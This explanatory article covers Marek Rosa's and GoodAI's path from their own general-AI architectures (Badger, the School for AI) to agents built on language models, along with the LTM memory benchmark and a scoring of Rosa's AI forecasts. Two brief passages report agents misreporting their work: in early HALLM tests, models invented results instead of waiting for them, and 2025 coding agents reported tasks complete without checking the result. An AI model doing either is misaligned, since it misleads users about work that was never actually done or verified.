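# Marek Rosa on how near general AI is and what large language models changed

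## Rosa, GoodAI and the plan for general AI before language models

Marek Rosa is a programmer and entrepreneur in Prague who founded the game studio Keen Software House, which started in 2010, and GoodAI, which does research on general artificial intelligence with funding from Keen. Keen's best-known game, Space Engineers, had sold more than 5 million copies by the time of Rosa's *My review of 2023 & Plans and predictions for 2024* (2024). Since 2015 Rosa has set out in blog posts, papers and interviews how and how soon he thinks machines will reach human-level intelligence. For most of that time, large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, played no part in his plan. GoodAI designed its own learning systems and turned to language models only in 2021 and 2022.

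Some sources date GoodAI to 2014, when the work started, and others to 2015, when the company was publicly launched. Rosa has used both years himself. In *Announcing GoodAI*, Rosa (2015) told Keen's players on 7 July 2015 that the company had begun in January 2014 as a research project inside the studio, and that he had put $10 million into it about a year and a half before the announcement. A year after the launch, Rosa (2016) reported in *GoodAI One Year Later* that he had kept adding funds, and his 2024 review puts his investment at over $12 million. The funding let the company do basic research without having to turn out a product within a year or two, as he told AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016).

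GoodAI's stated mission was to develop general AI as fast as possible, "to help humanity and understand the universe". Rosa chose AI because he expected it to one day transform every other field he considered working in, while progress in those fields would not do the same for AI. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2017) gave the example that better medicine will not give anyone human-level AI.

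### General and narrow AI

Rosa usually explains general AI by contrast with narrow AI. In 2016 he told Radio Prague (*GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1*) that a narrow system works well only at what its designers trained it to do. A face-recognition program, for example, cannot apply its knowledge in another domain, ask for clarification or build one skill on another. General AI (AGI) can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In a 2022 interview for the Prague organisation prg.ai (*Marek Rosa*), he distinguished the two by what the developer knows beforehand. The developer of a narrow system knows the task and can measure performance on it, while the developer of a general one has to assume that the task is unknown.

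GoodAI uses "agent" to mean a decision-making unit that takes in information from an environment and acts on it. Continual learning means gaining new skills during use without losing old ones or retraining from scratch. Rosa earlier called this gradual learning, which he defined for Red Herring in 2017 as acquiring new skills without forgetting the previous ones, and recombining them to deal with unseen problems. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Rosa describes one most plainly in a mini-story from May 2023, narrated by a language model whose purpose is to forecast the next word in a sequence.

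### Why deep learning looked like the wrong road

Rosa wrote in 2024 that for many years he had little belief in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, usually on large amounts of data. He thought such models could neither generalise nor learn continually, and so could not lead to general AI. GoodAI therefore worked on its own architectures.

Both complaints had some basis in how networks work. A network's knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so the network learns nothing lasting from use. Further training on a new task tends to overwrite what the network could do before. Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, made the company's case about generalising in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018). She said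 that the successes of neural networks rested on huge numbers of examples and a lot of computing power, while people learn from few examples and carry what they learn into new domains. Her example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go without human examples but could not easily apply its ability to anything else.

Rosa's 2024 explanation is a recollection, but the requirements he published at the time agree with it. Previewing the company's first roadmap in *GoodAI*, Rosa (2015) asked for a system that could add knowledge without erasing what it had, learn from a single example, and generalise before specialising. The test tasks were small: Pong, Mastermind and a water maze. He listed natural language and reasoning among the topics for later roadmaps.

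Rosa did not doubt neural networks themselves. GoodAI used them throughout, and in 2017 he told Red Herring that deep learning's results in narrow domains had been a positive surprise. But he did not believe that a collection of such results would turn into a general system. He told prg.ai that he had wanted to pursue general AI from the start, even if that meant being completely stuck for the first five years.

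### A school for a machine

Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) set out the full plan in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, published that November. They treat intelligence as a tool for searching for solutions. Most problems have far too many possible solutions to try one by one, so an intelligent system needs skills, by which they mean anything that narrows the search, from detecting an edge in a picture to using a language. The most valuable skill is the ability to build new skills out of old ones. In their example, a newborn who has to get to the airport will almost certainly fail by trial and error, but a child who has first learned to crawl, then to walk and open doors, has a chance.

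From this the paper derives five stages of development:

- **Stage 0:** nobody has written any code.
- **Stage 1:** the AI has learned nothing, but its programmers have built in a few very general abilities, above all the capacity to accumulate skills.
- **Stage 2:** a teacher trains it in simple general skills, including a simple language, and corrects it with an error signal.
- **Stage 3:** it takes instructions and feedback through language, learns complex and specialised skills and explores on its own.
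- **Stage 4:** human-level general AI, which can solve as many tasks as most humans at least as accurately, and which goes on improving itself until it passes that level.

The roadmap did not allow skipping ahead to later skills. In *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*, the post that accompanied the release, Rosa (2016) described each skill as a stepping stone to the next. This rule applies the demand for continual learning very strictly. Rosa and Feyereisl counted even chess and checkers as open problems, because existing programs had solved them in isolation rather than by building on earlier skills.

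The other complaint, about learning from masses of examples, led to the School for AI. This was to be a simulated world with simplified physics, where the AI would work through a curriculum, an ordered set of learning tasks. Because a teacher would pick each task, the AI would have only a small area to search and should need less data. Rosa and Feyereisl contrasted this with the field's usual training on narrow, fixed datasets. They also expected this to make the AI safer, since an AI with familiar skills would be more likely to reuse them than to invent a harmful strategy.

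While building the school, the team found it very hard to tell the AI what a task was, because they shared no language with it and the teacher had only hardcoded signals. So the team concentrated on early language acquisition. Rosa told Radio Prague that teaching should get much easier once the AI could communicate in words.

The framework paper lists several weaknesses in its own approach. Supervision might take more labour than the company could supply. The order of lessons might also leave the AI stuck with second-best solutions, just as a child who can walk will walk every time and never find out whether flying would have been better. The theory also had no working formalisation, so there was no agreed way to measure a task's difficulty or find the best order of skills.

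GoodAI then launched the General AI Challenge in February 2017 to get outsiders to work on the central problem. It offered $5 million in prize money, to be paid out over several years, and its first round was about gradual learning. Rosa explained that the aim was for agents to learn new, unseen tasks efficiently, with as little training data and computing power as possible, rather than to get the highest score on any particular problem. Gradual learning came first because an architecture that had it could take on further abilities more easily.

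### Badger

By 2019 GoodAI had tried approaches ranging from biologically inspired designs to deep learning. It was now asking more specifically what building blocks make up an agent that can adapt its own internal structure as it learns, and whether a training process, rather than a programmer, could discover them. The company's answer was Badger, an architecture named after the honey badger.

*BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) describes a Badger agent as many small units called experts. All experts share one policy, a function that determines how an expert reacts and that can be a neural network, but each has its own memory, or internal state. At every step, an expert takes in messages from other experts, any observations from outside, and its previous state. The policy turns these into new messages and an updated state. The experts may exchange several rounds of messages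 within one step, for instance until they agree.

Learning happens at two levels. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights of the shared policy over many generations of agents and many environments, and rewards agents that adapt quickly. The inner loop is one agent's lifetime, during which the policy stays fixed and the agent can learn a new task only through the messages its experts send and the changes in their memories. The outer loop should therefore produce a learning algorithm, a way for experts to work out solutions together, rather than the solution to any one task. For prg.ai, Rosa compared the policy to DNA that all the experts share, the inner loop to a lifetime and the outer loop to evolution.

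This was the most direct response to Rosa's doubts about deep learning. If an agent can learn without changing its weights, new learning cannot overwrite the weights that hold its general abilities. The designers also expected a single policy, shared by all experts, to generalise better than existing methods, and they could enlarge an agent by copying an expert, without retraining. Badger was still built largely from deep learning components. In one version, experts used attention to choose which other experts to communicate with. Attention is a mechanism from the Transformer, the network design that language models also use.

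Training was hard. Experts that start with identical memories and receive identical inputs behave identically, so the team had to make them differ, for example by giving them random starting states. The signal that improves the policy also has to travel back through every step of the inner loop and every round of messages, and Rosa and colleagues thought this might require better optimisation methods.

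The Badger paper reported initial results that showed generalisation and scalability. In the launch post, *GoodAI* (2019), Rosa more modestly called the prototypes very basic proofs of concept on toy tasks, with lifelong learning and transfer between tasks still to be demonstrated. A reader, Maciej M., objected under the post that people create most of their own goals, whereas Badger's designers would have to specify in advance what it should optimise. Rosa replied that the outer loop needed only one such measure, the time an agent takes to adapt to new tasks. He believed the policy could learn to generate further criteria by itself, but no experiment had tested this. In 2022 he told prg.ai that Badger had not yet produced practical results. The harshest criticism he had heard, which seems fair, was that GoodAI had not proven Badger more efficient than the alternatives.

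### How soon, as Rosa saw it before 2022

The best-known early figure comes from Radio Prague, which reported in 2016 that GoodAI hoped to achieve its goals "within as little as 10 years". The interviewer chose those words, which give the short end of a range. Rosa said in the same conversation that the goal was an AI with a human-level skill set, which is stage 4 of the framework.

GoodAI's office also had a countdown clock, set up in 2016. On 18 February 2017 Rosa wrote that it showed 3,482 days and 11 hours left until general AI. It would therefore run out around 1 September 2026, which suggests that it started at ten years, about the beginning of September 2016. The clock was meant to keep the team focused and was not Rosa's forecast. In the same post he said he did not know how long general AI would take. It could be 3 years or 30, though he believed it would happen this century. In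 another post that month Rosa (2017) hoped, with a smiley, to reach general AI before the Challenge's prize money ran out. The team still had far to go. In August 2017 Synced (2017), a publication on AI, placed it between stage 0 and stage 1.

A year later GoodAI co-hosted a conference on human-level AI in Prague, where Rosa sounded more confident but was no more precise. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) quotes him as saying he thinks "we are almost there" and that general AI could happen any day, though he declined to predict whether it would take 3 years or 30. When the organisers, partly in fun, pressed speakers for a date, he chose ten years ahead because that was vague and anything can happen in ten years. Taken literally, this means 2028, two years later than the clock. His answer was not unusual there, since 37 percent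 of the attendees who answered a poll expected human-level AI within ten years.

After that, Rosa and GoodAI stopped giving numerical estimates of when general AI would arrive. The Badger launch post of December 2019 put it "years in the future", even as Rosa doubled his yearly funding for the company. In June 2021 GoodAI (2021) published a research roadmap for the coming year that covered learning to learn, lifelong learning, open-endedness, and the generalisation of learned algorithms. These were more or less the same requirements as in 2015. In the 2022 interview with prg.ai, Rosa gave no date, said GoodAI was at the beginning of fundamental research, and mentioned that the team making its AI game had recently switched to pre-trained language models.

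## Why Rosa turned to large language models, and what the models lack

Rosa changed his mind because of GoodAI's work on AI People, a video game whose characters talk and act without a script. The company had been working on the game since 2019. Rosa wrote in his January 2024 review that while building it in 2021 and 2022, the team realised that language models had "excellent potential" as the reasoning engine of an agent. The model works out what the agent should think, say or do next, while ordinary software around it stores memories, organises plans and carries out actions.

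Rosa weighed this against GoodAI's own architectures, which he put "basically at TRL 2-3" on NASA's scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from 1 to 9. Level 2 means a concept and a possible use for it have been formulated, level 3 means experiments have shown that the critical part can work, and level 9 means the system is proven in operation. The rating fits Badger's very basic prototypes. Language models already worked, and universities and companies were building an ecosystem around them. Rosa thought that if GoodAI stayed on its path, it risked needing another 20 years while language models flourished, so he chose to adapt.

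Rosa gave no calculation for the 20 years, but his argument does not depend on the exact number, because even a much shorter delay would have left GoodAI behind if language models kept improving.

In a late 2024 interview with Kabát (2024), published as *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*, Rosa emphasised GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He said that deep learning had not convinced him even at the time of GPT-2, and that everything changed with GPT-3 because it could generalise beyond its training data. The two accounts are compatible, since GPT-3 could have been his reason for turning to language models and the game a place to try them out. But GPT-3 resolved only one of his two old complaints about deep learning. It generalised, but it still didn't learn from use, and much of GoodAI's later work on language models went into that problem.

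### The case for a reasoning engine

Rosa never set out his argument formally, but in essence he argues that language models already work, that they are not yet general AI, and that developers can add the missing parts outside the model.

The game itself was the early evidence that the models worked. GoodAI's *The Future of AI in Games* (2022), the transcript of a talk Rosa gave in Prague that October, explains the method. The game writes a text description of a character's personality, surroundings, past events and dialogue so far. The model predicts the next few sentences of the story, and the game converts them into actions it can show on screen. In one demonstration, a player asked a merchant for a sunflower. The merchant sent another character for a seed, and a farmer planted and watered it. In a less successful demonstration, a character called Petra agreed to hand over a gold ingot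 but then threw honey at the player twice. Rosa estimated that running the model cost $1 per player per hour, which was too much for a game he wanted to release.

The models worked where mistakes did little harm, which was one of Rosa's reasons for choosing a game. A bad answer makes a character look stupid, but it doesn't cause a car crash. He also argued that he would have to solve the game's problems for general AI anyway. A few chosen demonstrations are weak evidence that the models were reliable, but they are better evidence for Rosa's comparison with Badger, because Badger had not produced any practical results by then.

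Rosa explained why a program trained to predict text could be able to reason in a December 2022 interview, days after ChatGPT came out, which GoodAI republished as *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023). He gave the example of someone asked to continue a mystery novel, who will do it badly by guessing from the words alone and better by considering how the world works and what the characters want. Rosa thought large models had come to predict in this second way, though arguably not as humans do. The example shows why understanding would improve prediction, but not how much understanding any particular model has.

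Rosa's statements from late 2022 differ in tone on whether language models were general AI. In the October talk he defined general AI as a system that adapts to new tasks on the fly, sets its own goals and keeps improving itself, and he said that current language models could not improve themselves. Two months later he called ChatGPT "just a step before general AI", while noting that it was not fully autonomous and could not learn from its mistakes. ChatGPT was close to general AI in the range of text-based tasks it could handle, but it still lacked the abilities central to his October definition.

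The claim that developers can fill the gaps from outside the models is the least certain part of the argument, and whether it holds depends on the gap.

### The gaps, one by one

Rosa's list of what the models lack changed little between 2022 and 2024. In the October talk, he called the lack of memory the biggest limitation. A language model is stateless: it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the game has to supply the past again with each call. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was then so small that a character could lose track of its personality as newer text filled the space.

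Continual learning is a separate gap from long-term memory, although Rosa often treats the two together. An agent with a perfect record of its past might still repeat a task a hundred times without getting better at it, as Rosa also pointed out in the talk. Rosa (2023) described the company's designs the following July in *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents*. He called long-term memory the foundation for continual learning, which is a more careful claim than saying that memory is enough.

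For planning, GoodAI ran the model in a loop. The agent receives a goal and checks whether the game's basic actions can achieve it. If they can, it makes a plan and carries it out. If not, it keeps breaking the goal into simpler tasks until basic actions are enough. When a plan fails, the agent uses the feedback to revise it. The loop structures the process, but the model still has to choose sensible subtasks and detect when one has failed.

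Cost was one limit on the characters' agency. In 2022 the game called the model mostly during conversations, so its characters tended to wait for the player. Rosa wanted them to act on their own, which would require a call every one to five seconds and cost perhaps $10 an hour. He also proposed feeding a character's predicted thoughts back in as input to the next step, so that one thought could lead to another, which he considered not very different from how people think.

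Of the models' gaps, a wrapper could do least about unreliability. Rosa wrote in July 2023 that small changes to a prompt could produce very different answers, and that the output was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The models also made things up, such as a river on an island that had none. Some invention is welcome in a game, since a character with made-up parents is more engaging, and Rosa wanted to stop only the inventions that contradicted the game world. He told CzechCrunch that ChatGPT's confident errors could be fixed, but that until they were, users had to check the facts and code it gave them.

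GoodAI's *HALLM* (2023) describes an agent of the same name, meant to address several of these faults together. It works through a Python terminal, where a programmer types a line of code and sees the result. In early tests, the models tried to answer everything in a single step, rarely asked for missing information, and invented results rather than wait for them. So the team prompted the model to write as if it were typing into a terminal. A program runs the model's code line by line. As soon as the terminal returns any output, including an error, the program stops, discards the remaining lines and sends the output to the model, which continues from there.

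Discarding the rest of the lines matters most, because a model that has already written ten lines has usually assumed what the first one would return. Throwing the others away makes it respond to what actually happened. HALLM could also ask the user for help and declare a task finished. GoodAI published demonstrations of HALLM but no success rates, so the evidence shows that the method can work but not how often. The post described giving language models the ability to learn continually, but HALLM could learn from its mistakes only while they fit in its context.

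### How an external memory works

A language model answers from its weights and the text in its context. Castillo, Davidson and colleagues pointed out in *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark* (2024) that frequent retraining is impractical, so users can influence what the model knows only through the context. An external memory therefore works by selecting old information to put back into the context.

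The more elaborate of the two agents they tested did this in three steps:

- **Storing:** a program cuts the conversation into overlapping pieces and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together.
- **Retrieving:** when a message arrives, the model writes search queries, and the program finds the stored pieces closest in meaning. It adds them to the prompt in order of time, with timestamps, and they may take up half of it.
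- **Updating:** the model keeps a scratchpad, a short structured record of things that change, such as a shopping list, and rewrites it as new information comes in.

Rosa's October 2022 talk included an example from another group's work on GPT-3. A user asked for a word similar to "good", got a wrong answer, and explained that "similar" meant similar in meaning. The system saved the correction. When the user later asked for a word similar to "surprised", the system retrieved the correction and added it to the prompt, and GPT-3 answered "amazed" without any change to its weights.

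Changing a model's weights can improve a skill in general but may damage older skills. Storing a memory avoids that risk, and people can read and correct the memory, but it helps only if the search finds it and the model uses it properly. Badger also relied on memories for new learning, but GoodAI meant to train Badger's policy specifically to learn this way, while language models had mainly learned to predict text.

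GoodAI built this kind of memory into an open-source assistant, Charlie Mnemonic, in March 2024. Alloin, Hovorka and colleagues (2024) described it in *Introducing Charlie Mnemonic* as a combination of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GoodAI's memory system. A user could dictate a shopping list over several weeks and then ask for the whole list, or teach Charlie to write to Anna in a different style than to John. New information could modify older memories, but the system never deleted anything. If the user told Charlie to stop doing something, it would stop, but the original instruction stayed in storage. The memory stayed on the user's computer, although GPT-4 processed the prompts on OpenAI's servers.

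The announcement's claim that Charlie was the first personal assistant with long-term memory is hard to accept without qualification, because OpenAI had already announced a test of memory in ChatGPT, a much larger product, on 13 February, as Metz (2024) reported in *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now*. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) explained that ChatGPT saved short notes and put them into the context of later conversations, and that users could delete them one by one. Charlie's memory was more ambitious, but the basic idea was the same.

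### The LTM Benchmark

GoodAI needed a way to tell whether its memory systems were getting better, and published the LTM Benchmark in February 2024. Most tests of long memory require the model to find a fact hidden in a large document. The LTM Benchmark instead uses one long conversation in which many tasks overlap, so that messages from one task serve as distractions for the others. The tester might add toothpaste to a shopping list, tell a joke, change the user's name, and much later ask what is on the list.

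The final version of the test appears in *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), a paper Rosa co-wrote. It has 11 kinds of task, each run three times. They include recalling which joke the tester told a given time ago, giving directions through a fictional town, and dealing with a waiter who brings the wrong dish. Each kind of task is scored from 0 to 1, so the maximum total is 11. The team varied the memory span, the length of conversation over which the relevant information is spread, from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also ran the tasks separately, without interruptions. Together, the runs cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours.

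The table gives some of the scores Castillo-Bolado and colleagues reported. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Separate tasks | 2,000 span* | 120,000 span | 200,000 span | 500,000 span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with GoodAI memory | 8,000 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
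| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with GoodAI memory | 16,384 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with GoodAI memory | 16,384 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

*Out of 10, because one kind of task was too long to include.

The clearest support for Rosa's approach comes from Llama 3, because its context window was the same size with and without the memory. At the longest span, the memory raised its score from 0.2 to 4.8. Overlapping the tasks also lowered Llama 3's score, from 8.2 to 1.9, even at a span of 2,000 tokens, which fitted easily into its window.

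Claude 3 Opus did better without the added memory at 120,000 tokens, when the whole span fitted into its context window, and better with it at 500,000, when the span no longer fitted. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose window could hold every span, outscored every memory agent from 32,000 tokens up. Its lead over the best of them at 500,000 tokens was 1.2 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so that result alone is weak evidence. But the pattern suggests that an external memory mainly made up for a short context window, and worked less well than showing the model the whole conversation. The paper's claim that short-context models with memory matched or beat those with larger contexts is too strong given Gemini's scores.

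The case for memory was stronger on price. In the first version of the test, Castillo and colleagues found that their agents did 13 percent better than GPT-4 turbo on the longer conversations for less than 16 percent of the cost. For the second version, GoodAI's *LTM Benchmark* (2024) reported 92 percent of Claude 3 Opus's performance for 6 percent of its cost. The savings came mostly from sending the model far less text each time.

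That second version also showed that agents had trouble updating their memories. The testers had wiped an agent's memory between rounds in the first version, but now they only told it to disregard what had come before. Scores on the shopping list and the list of names dropped steeply. The agents retrieved old names without the instruction to ignore them, or retrieved the instruction and applied it to the wrong facts. GoodAI concluded that agents needed a way to handle outdated memories, preferably without deleting them, since an agent may still need to know what used to be true.

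GoodAI designed both the test and the memory agents that did best in it. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also acknowledge that three repetitions per task do not give very reliable results. The benchmark measures memory better than continual learning. It tests whether an agent can recall, combine and update what it was told, but the paper leaves to future work whether learning one thing helps an agent with another. Such transfer between skills had been Rosa's central demand since 2015.

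### Memory and continual learning in 2026

Rosa's diagnosis has held up well, because researchers still consider continual learning an unsolved problem. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026), Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues write that large models surpass people in several domains but remain fundamentally limited in accumulating experience and adapting to a user over time. The paper grew out of an October 2025 seminar and has more than 20 authors from universities and companies.

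His remedy has held up less well, at least if it means leaving the model untouched. Dorovatas and colleagues note that most work on adapting agents now keeps the model frozen and adds to a store of memories, as GoodAI did. They see two main problems: the store either grows without limit or has to be compressed so hard that it may lose something important, and a frozen model can't adapt when its users or surroundings change fundamentally. Relying on very long contexts takes a lot of computation, and performance falls as the contexts grow. Frequently updating the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because the model still tends to forget what it knew.

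They propose combining the two. An agent would pick up new information quickly through an external memory. From time to time, between tasks, it would replay what it had stored and train the useful parts into its weights. Frequent use would then make the model itself more capable, which an external memory alone can't do. This is a research agenda, not a working system. Later in the year, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented another method for language models to retain knowledge as they learn.

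### From research to application

In his January 2024 review, Rosa answered "a resounding no" to someone who had asked whether GoodAI had abandoned general AI. He still believed that cheap and powerful machine intelligence would lead to a better and more interesting world, and thought nothing was more important. He then set out a mission that began with commercial products and agents built on language models, and ended with a promise to keep advancing the fundamentals of general AI. He added that GoodAI's primary objective had always been to develop practical products, not only to do science. That fits poorly with the company's early years, when he valued his funding because it freed the team from having to release a product soon.

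In a January 2025 review of the previous year, Rosa wrote that GoodAI had begun as a fundamental research company focused on general AI and had now reached the second stage of its mission, "applying AI to help humanity". He attributed the change to the many other companies by then working on language models and the infrastructure around them. The two main projects he named were AI People and Groundstation, a system for controlling drones used in security and search and rescue. Charlie Mnemonic was not one of them, and GoodAI's latest listed update for it dates from October 2024.

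Rosa presented the change as progress within the same mission and did not say he had given up on general AI. But he no longer promised to advance its fundamentals, and his plans for 2025 covered the Space Engineers games and AI People, with no research project on general AI.

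## How near Rosa thinks general AI is, and how the forecasts have held up

Rosa has not named a year for general AI in his yearly reviews or main interviews since 2023. He came closest in April 2023, when Forbes asked whether he would meet his own ten-year deadline. According to the English translation, GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), he answered that the plan "can be achieved" thanks to GPT systems, which others had invented and GoodAI would build on. The ten years, counted from the start of the office clock, ended around September 2026. But this was a company target, and he said only that it could be met. GoodAI did not meet it. Rosa merged the company into Keen in 2025, and his priorities for 2026 were games and drones.

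The other hint is in the January 2024 review, where Rosa hoped that politics wouldn't get worse in 2024 or in the "years leading to the technological singularity". The singularity usually means the point when AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He evidently expected one, and "years" suggests that he didn't think it was centuries away, but the remark doesn't give a date.

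Rosa's dated forecasts are mostly about particular abilities, such as agents that can work for hours. Such an ability can arrive when he predicted while general AI remains far off, because a system may have it and still be unable to learn from experience. Economic effects also depend on what the ability costs and whether anyone adopts it.

### Why he opposed a pause

Rosa gave the Forbes interview shortly after Elon Musk and other technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. He called such appeals "downright foolish" and said that ten years of hysteria about AI had improved nothing and six more months would solve nothing either. He thought that theoretical articles would not make AI safe, and that people would learn to build working systems only by continuing to train and test them.

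He did accept some regulation and compared it to the rules for medicines. He wouldn't want to take an untested drug, but he thought heavy regulation made drug development very slow, and he didn't want the same for AI. In Rosa (2025), his blog's description of him included the word "accelerationist", meaning someone who wants technology to advance faster.

The first risk he named was that AI would take people's jobs. The second was that it would kill everyone, which he considered about as unlikely as a meteor doing so. He gave no calculation for this, and other things he said in the interview make it harder to accept. He said that GoodAI's own agent might accidentally decide to do something dangerous, and that nobody would have a chance to control billions of such agents. He was reassured because the agents were slow enough for people to watch in real time and could not yet learn from their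 mistakes. Both limits were temporary, since he expected the agents to get faster and GoodAI was working to make them learn. The interview therefore gives a fair reason to be calm about the agents of 2023, but a much weaker reason to think later agents would be safe.

### The predictions for 2024

Rosa published his first list of global predictions in January 2024 and called them speculative, with "no guarantees of accuracy". The table scores the main technical ones against the year he gave.

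| Forecast for 2024 | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 comes out, with ten times better reasoning | Late | OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 |
| A revolution in continual learning | Held in part | Memory features spread, but researchers still called continual learning unsolved in 2026 |
| AI characters in games, with AI People leading | Held in part | GoodAI released an alpha version in September 2024 and later paused the project |
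| Consistent AI videos of ten minutes or more | Failed | OpenAI's Sora made clips of up to 20 seconds when it opened to the public that December |
| Chips with a model's weights frozen into them | Failed | Companies such as Groq sold fast inference, but on chips that load the weights |
| A robotics breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT | Failed | Tesla's Optimus robots still needed remote human help at a public event in October |

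The GPT-5 forecast was wrong by less than a year. *2025 recap sunday edition* (Peters, 2025), a personal newsletter, lists GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 among OpenAI's 2025 models. Nobody can score whether GPT-5's reasoning was ten times better, because reasoning has no agreed unit. Rosa's more useful claim, which he returned to a year later, was that the new model would bring agents closer to carrying out long plans reliably.

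Rosa announced a revolution in continual learning in his heading, but in the text he said only that models with long-term memory would "start to get more attention". That happened within weeks, when OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT. But Rosa also described a ChatGPT with an effectively infinite conversation, to which a user could teach new skills one after another, and that would be a much larger achievement than storing a user's preferences.

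Rosa's boldest forecast was of chips with a model's weights built into the circuit. A normal chip repeatedly fetches the weights from memory, which takes time and energy. Building them in avoids most of that fetching, but the chip can then run only one model. Rosa imagined GPT-4 running on a phone, producing a million tokens per second without draining the battery. Nobody sold anything like it in 2024. Such a chip would also suit GoodAI's external memory systems, which don't change the weights.

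### Agents that work for hours

In January 2025 Rosa predicted that a new generation of models would plan and carry out tasks that take hours and correct their own mistakes, without losing focus or getting stuck in loops. This is his most important forecast since the turn to language models, because it concerns the agents he had chosen as his route to general AI.

Rosa checked the forecast himself halfway through the year. In *Marek's Dev Diary*, Rosa (2025) described a week of using AI to program AI People, with the code editor Cursor and models from Anthropic and Google. The first results looked promising. Then he would ask for a change, test it without reading the code, find new bugs and ask again, until hours later he realised he was getting nowhere. When he asked Cursor to reformat part of a design document, it updated one section, missed another, left duplicates and did not check the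 result.

Rosa concluded that models could handle "minute-long tasks rather than day-long projects". He found them superhuman at these short tasks. Claude Opus 4, for example, wrote a complete Tetris game in seconds, which would have taken him days. He blamed the failures on the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. An experienced developer studies the relevant code, splits a change into testable parts, and reviews the result for side effects, while the agents of the time reasoned briefly, edited some files and reported the task complete. He was confident that better scaffolding would bring a breakthrough before the end of 2025.

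The evaluation organisation METR offers a way to score this forecast. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its original estimates were a little over two hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The forecast held by this measure. But a 50 percent success rate is far from reliable, and METR tests mostly software tasks with a clear way to check the answer.

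Judging by programmers' own experience, Rosa's forecast came true just before the year ended. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, as writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October 2025.

Rosa's diagnosis held up less well. Karpathy attributed the change to the models, which had become better, more coherent over long tasks and more tenacious. Better scaffolding may have helped too, but it would be hard to argue that the models had not been a bottleneck. This also casts doubt on his broader case for language models, which relied on developers being able to add most of what the models lacked from outside them.

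In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) reports that models were completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day and were improving faster than researchers could measure. He also describes experiments on messier work, including simulated vending machine businesses and a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. Models still struggled with such complex tasks. Rosa's forecast was not specific to software, so it held for programming but was still unsettled for work in general.

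The rest of the 2025 list is harder to score. Rosa expected assistants that watch a user's screen like a skilled colleague and offer advice without being asked, and he expected inference to become faster and cheaper. He did not say how good the assistants would be or how far costs would fall. His next review, *My review of 2025 & Plans for 2026* (Rosa, 2026), published on 1 January 2026, has no list of AI predictions.

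### Games in 2033

Rosa's longest forecast covers a decade. *Games in 2033* (Rosa, 2023), a revised version of an article he wrote for the magazine Level, sets out five stages through which AI would change video games. He gave no dates for the individual stages, so a stage that has not arrived by December 2026 does not yet count as a missed forecast.

The first stage is characters that perceive, plan, remember and pursue goals. AI People was GoodAI's attempt at it. Rosa had told Forbes that the game was "basically done" and would certainly come out in 2023, but the alpha version did not appear until September 2024. It later gained long-term memory and could use a language model running on the player's own computer, as the essay had predicted. The technology arrived early in the decade, but the product struggled. In January 2025 Rosa still wanted to turn AI People from a tech demo into a full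 game, and a year later he listed it as "paused, not cancelled". Several readers of the January 2026 review asked him to keep AI characters out of Space Engineers 2.

In the second stage, players create games by describing them to an AI, which writes the code and makes the artwork. This had begun by 2026, at least for small games. Willison (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a single prompt with a premise about a raccoon heist, and it built a full working game. GPT-5.6 Sol made a much better one from the same prompt. Rosa had thought GoodAI could skip the second stage and go straight to the third, but the second turned out to be one of the easiest to reach. In the Forbes interview, Rosa also forecast that within a few years three people could make a game that looks like Call of Duty. That forecast has not yet been settled.

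In the third and fourth stages, AI would run the game world itself. At first a model would decide five to ten times per second what happens in the game, while an ordinary game engine handled the physics and graphics. Later AI would take over those tasks as well, at 60 to 120 frames per second. Rosa argued that this could save computing power, because the AI would need to simulate only what the player can perceive. He had also put AI-simulated games on his list for 2024, as the natural next step for AI People.

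Researchers have made some progress on the fourth stage, although they haven't finished the third. In August 2024 a Google team showed a neural network simulating the shooter Doom at about 20 frames per second while someone played it. A year later Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could generate a world from a text description and let a user move around in it at 24 frames per second, though the world stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Both systems produced the picture directly and had none of the elaborate rules and goals Rosa wanted from the third stage.

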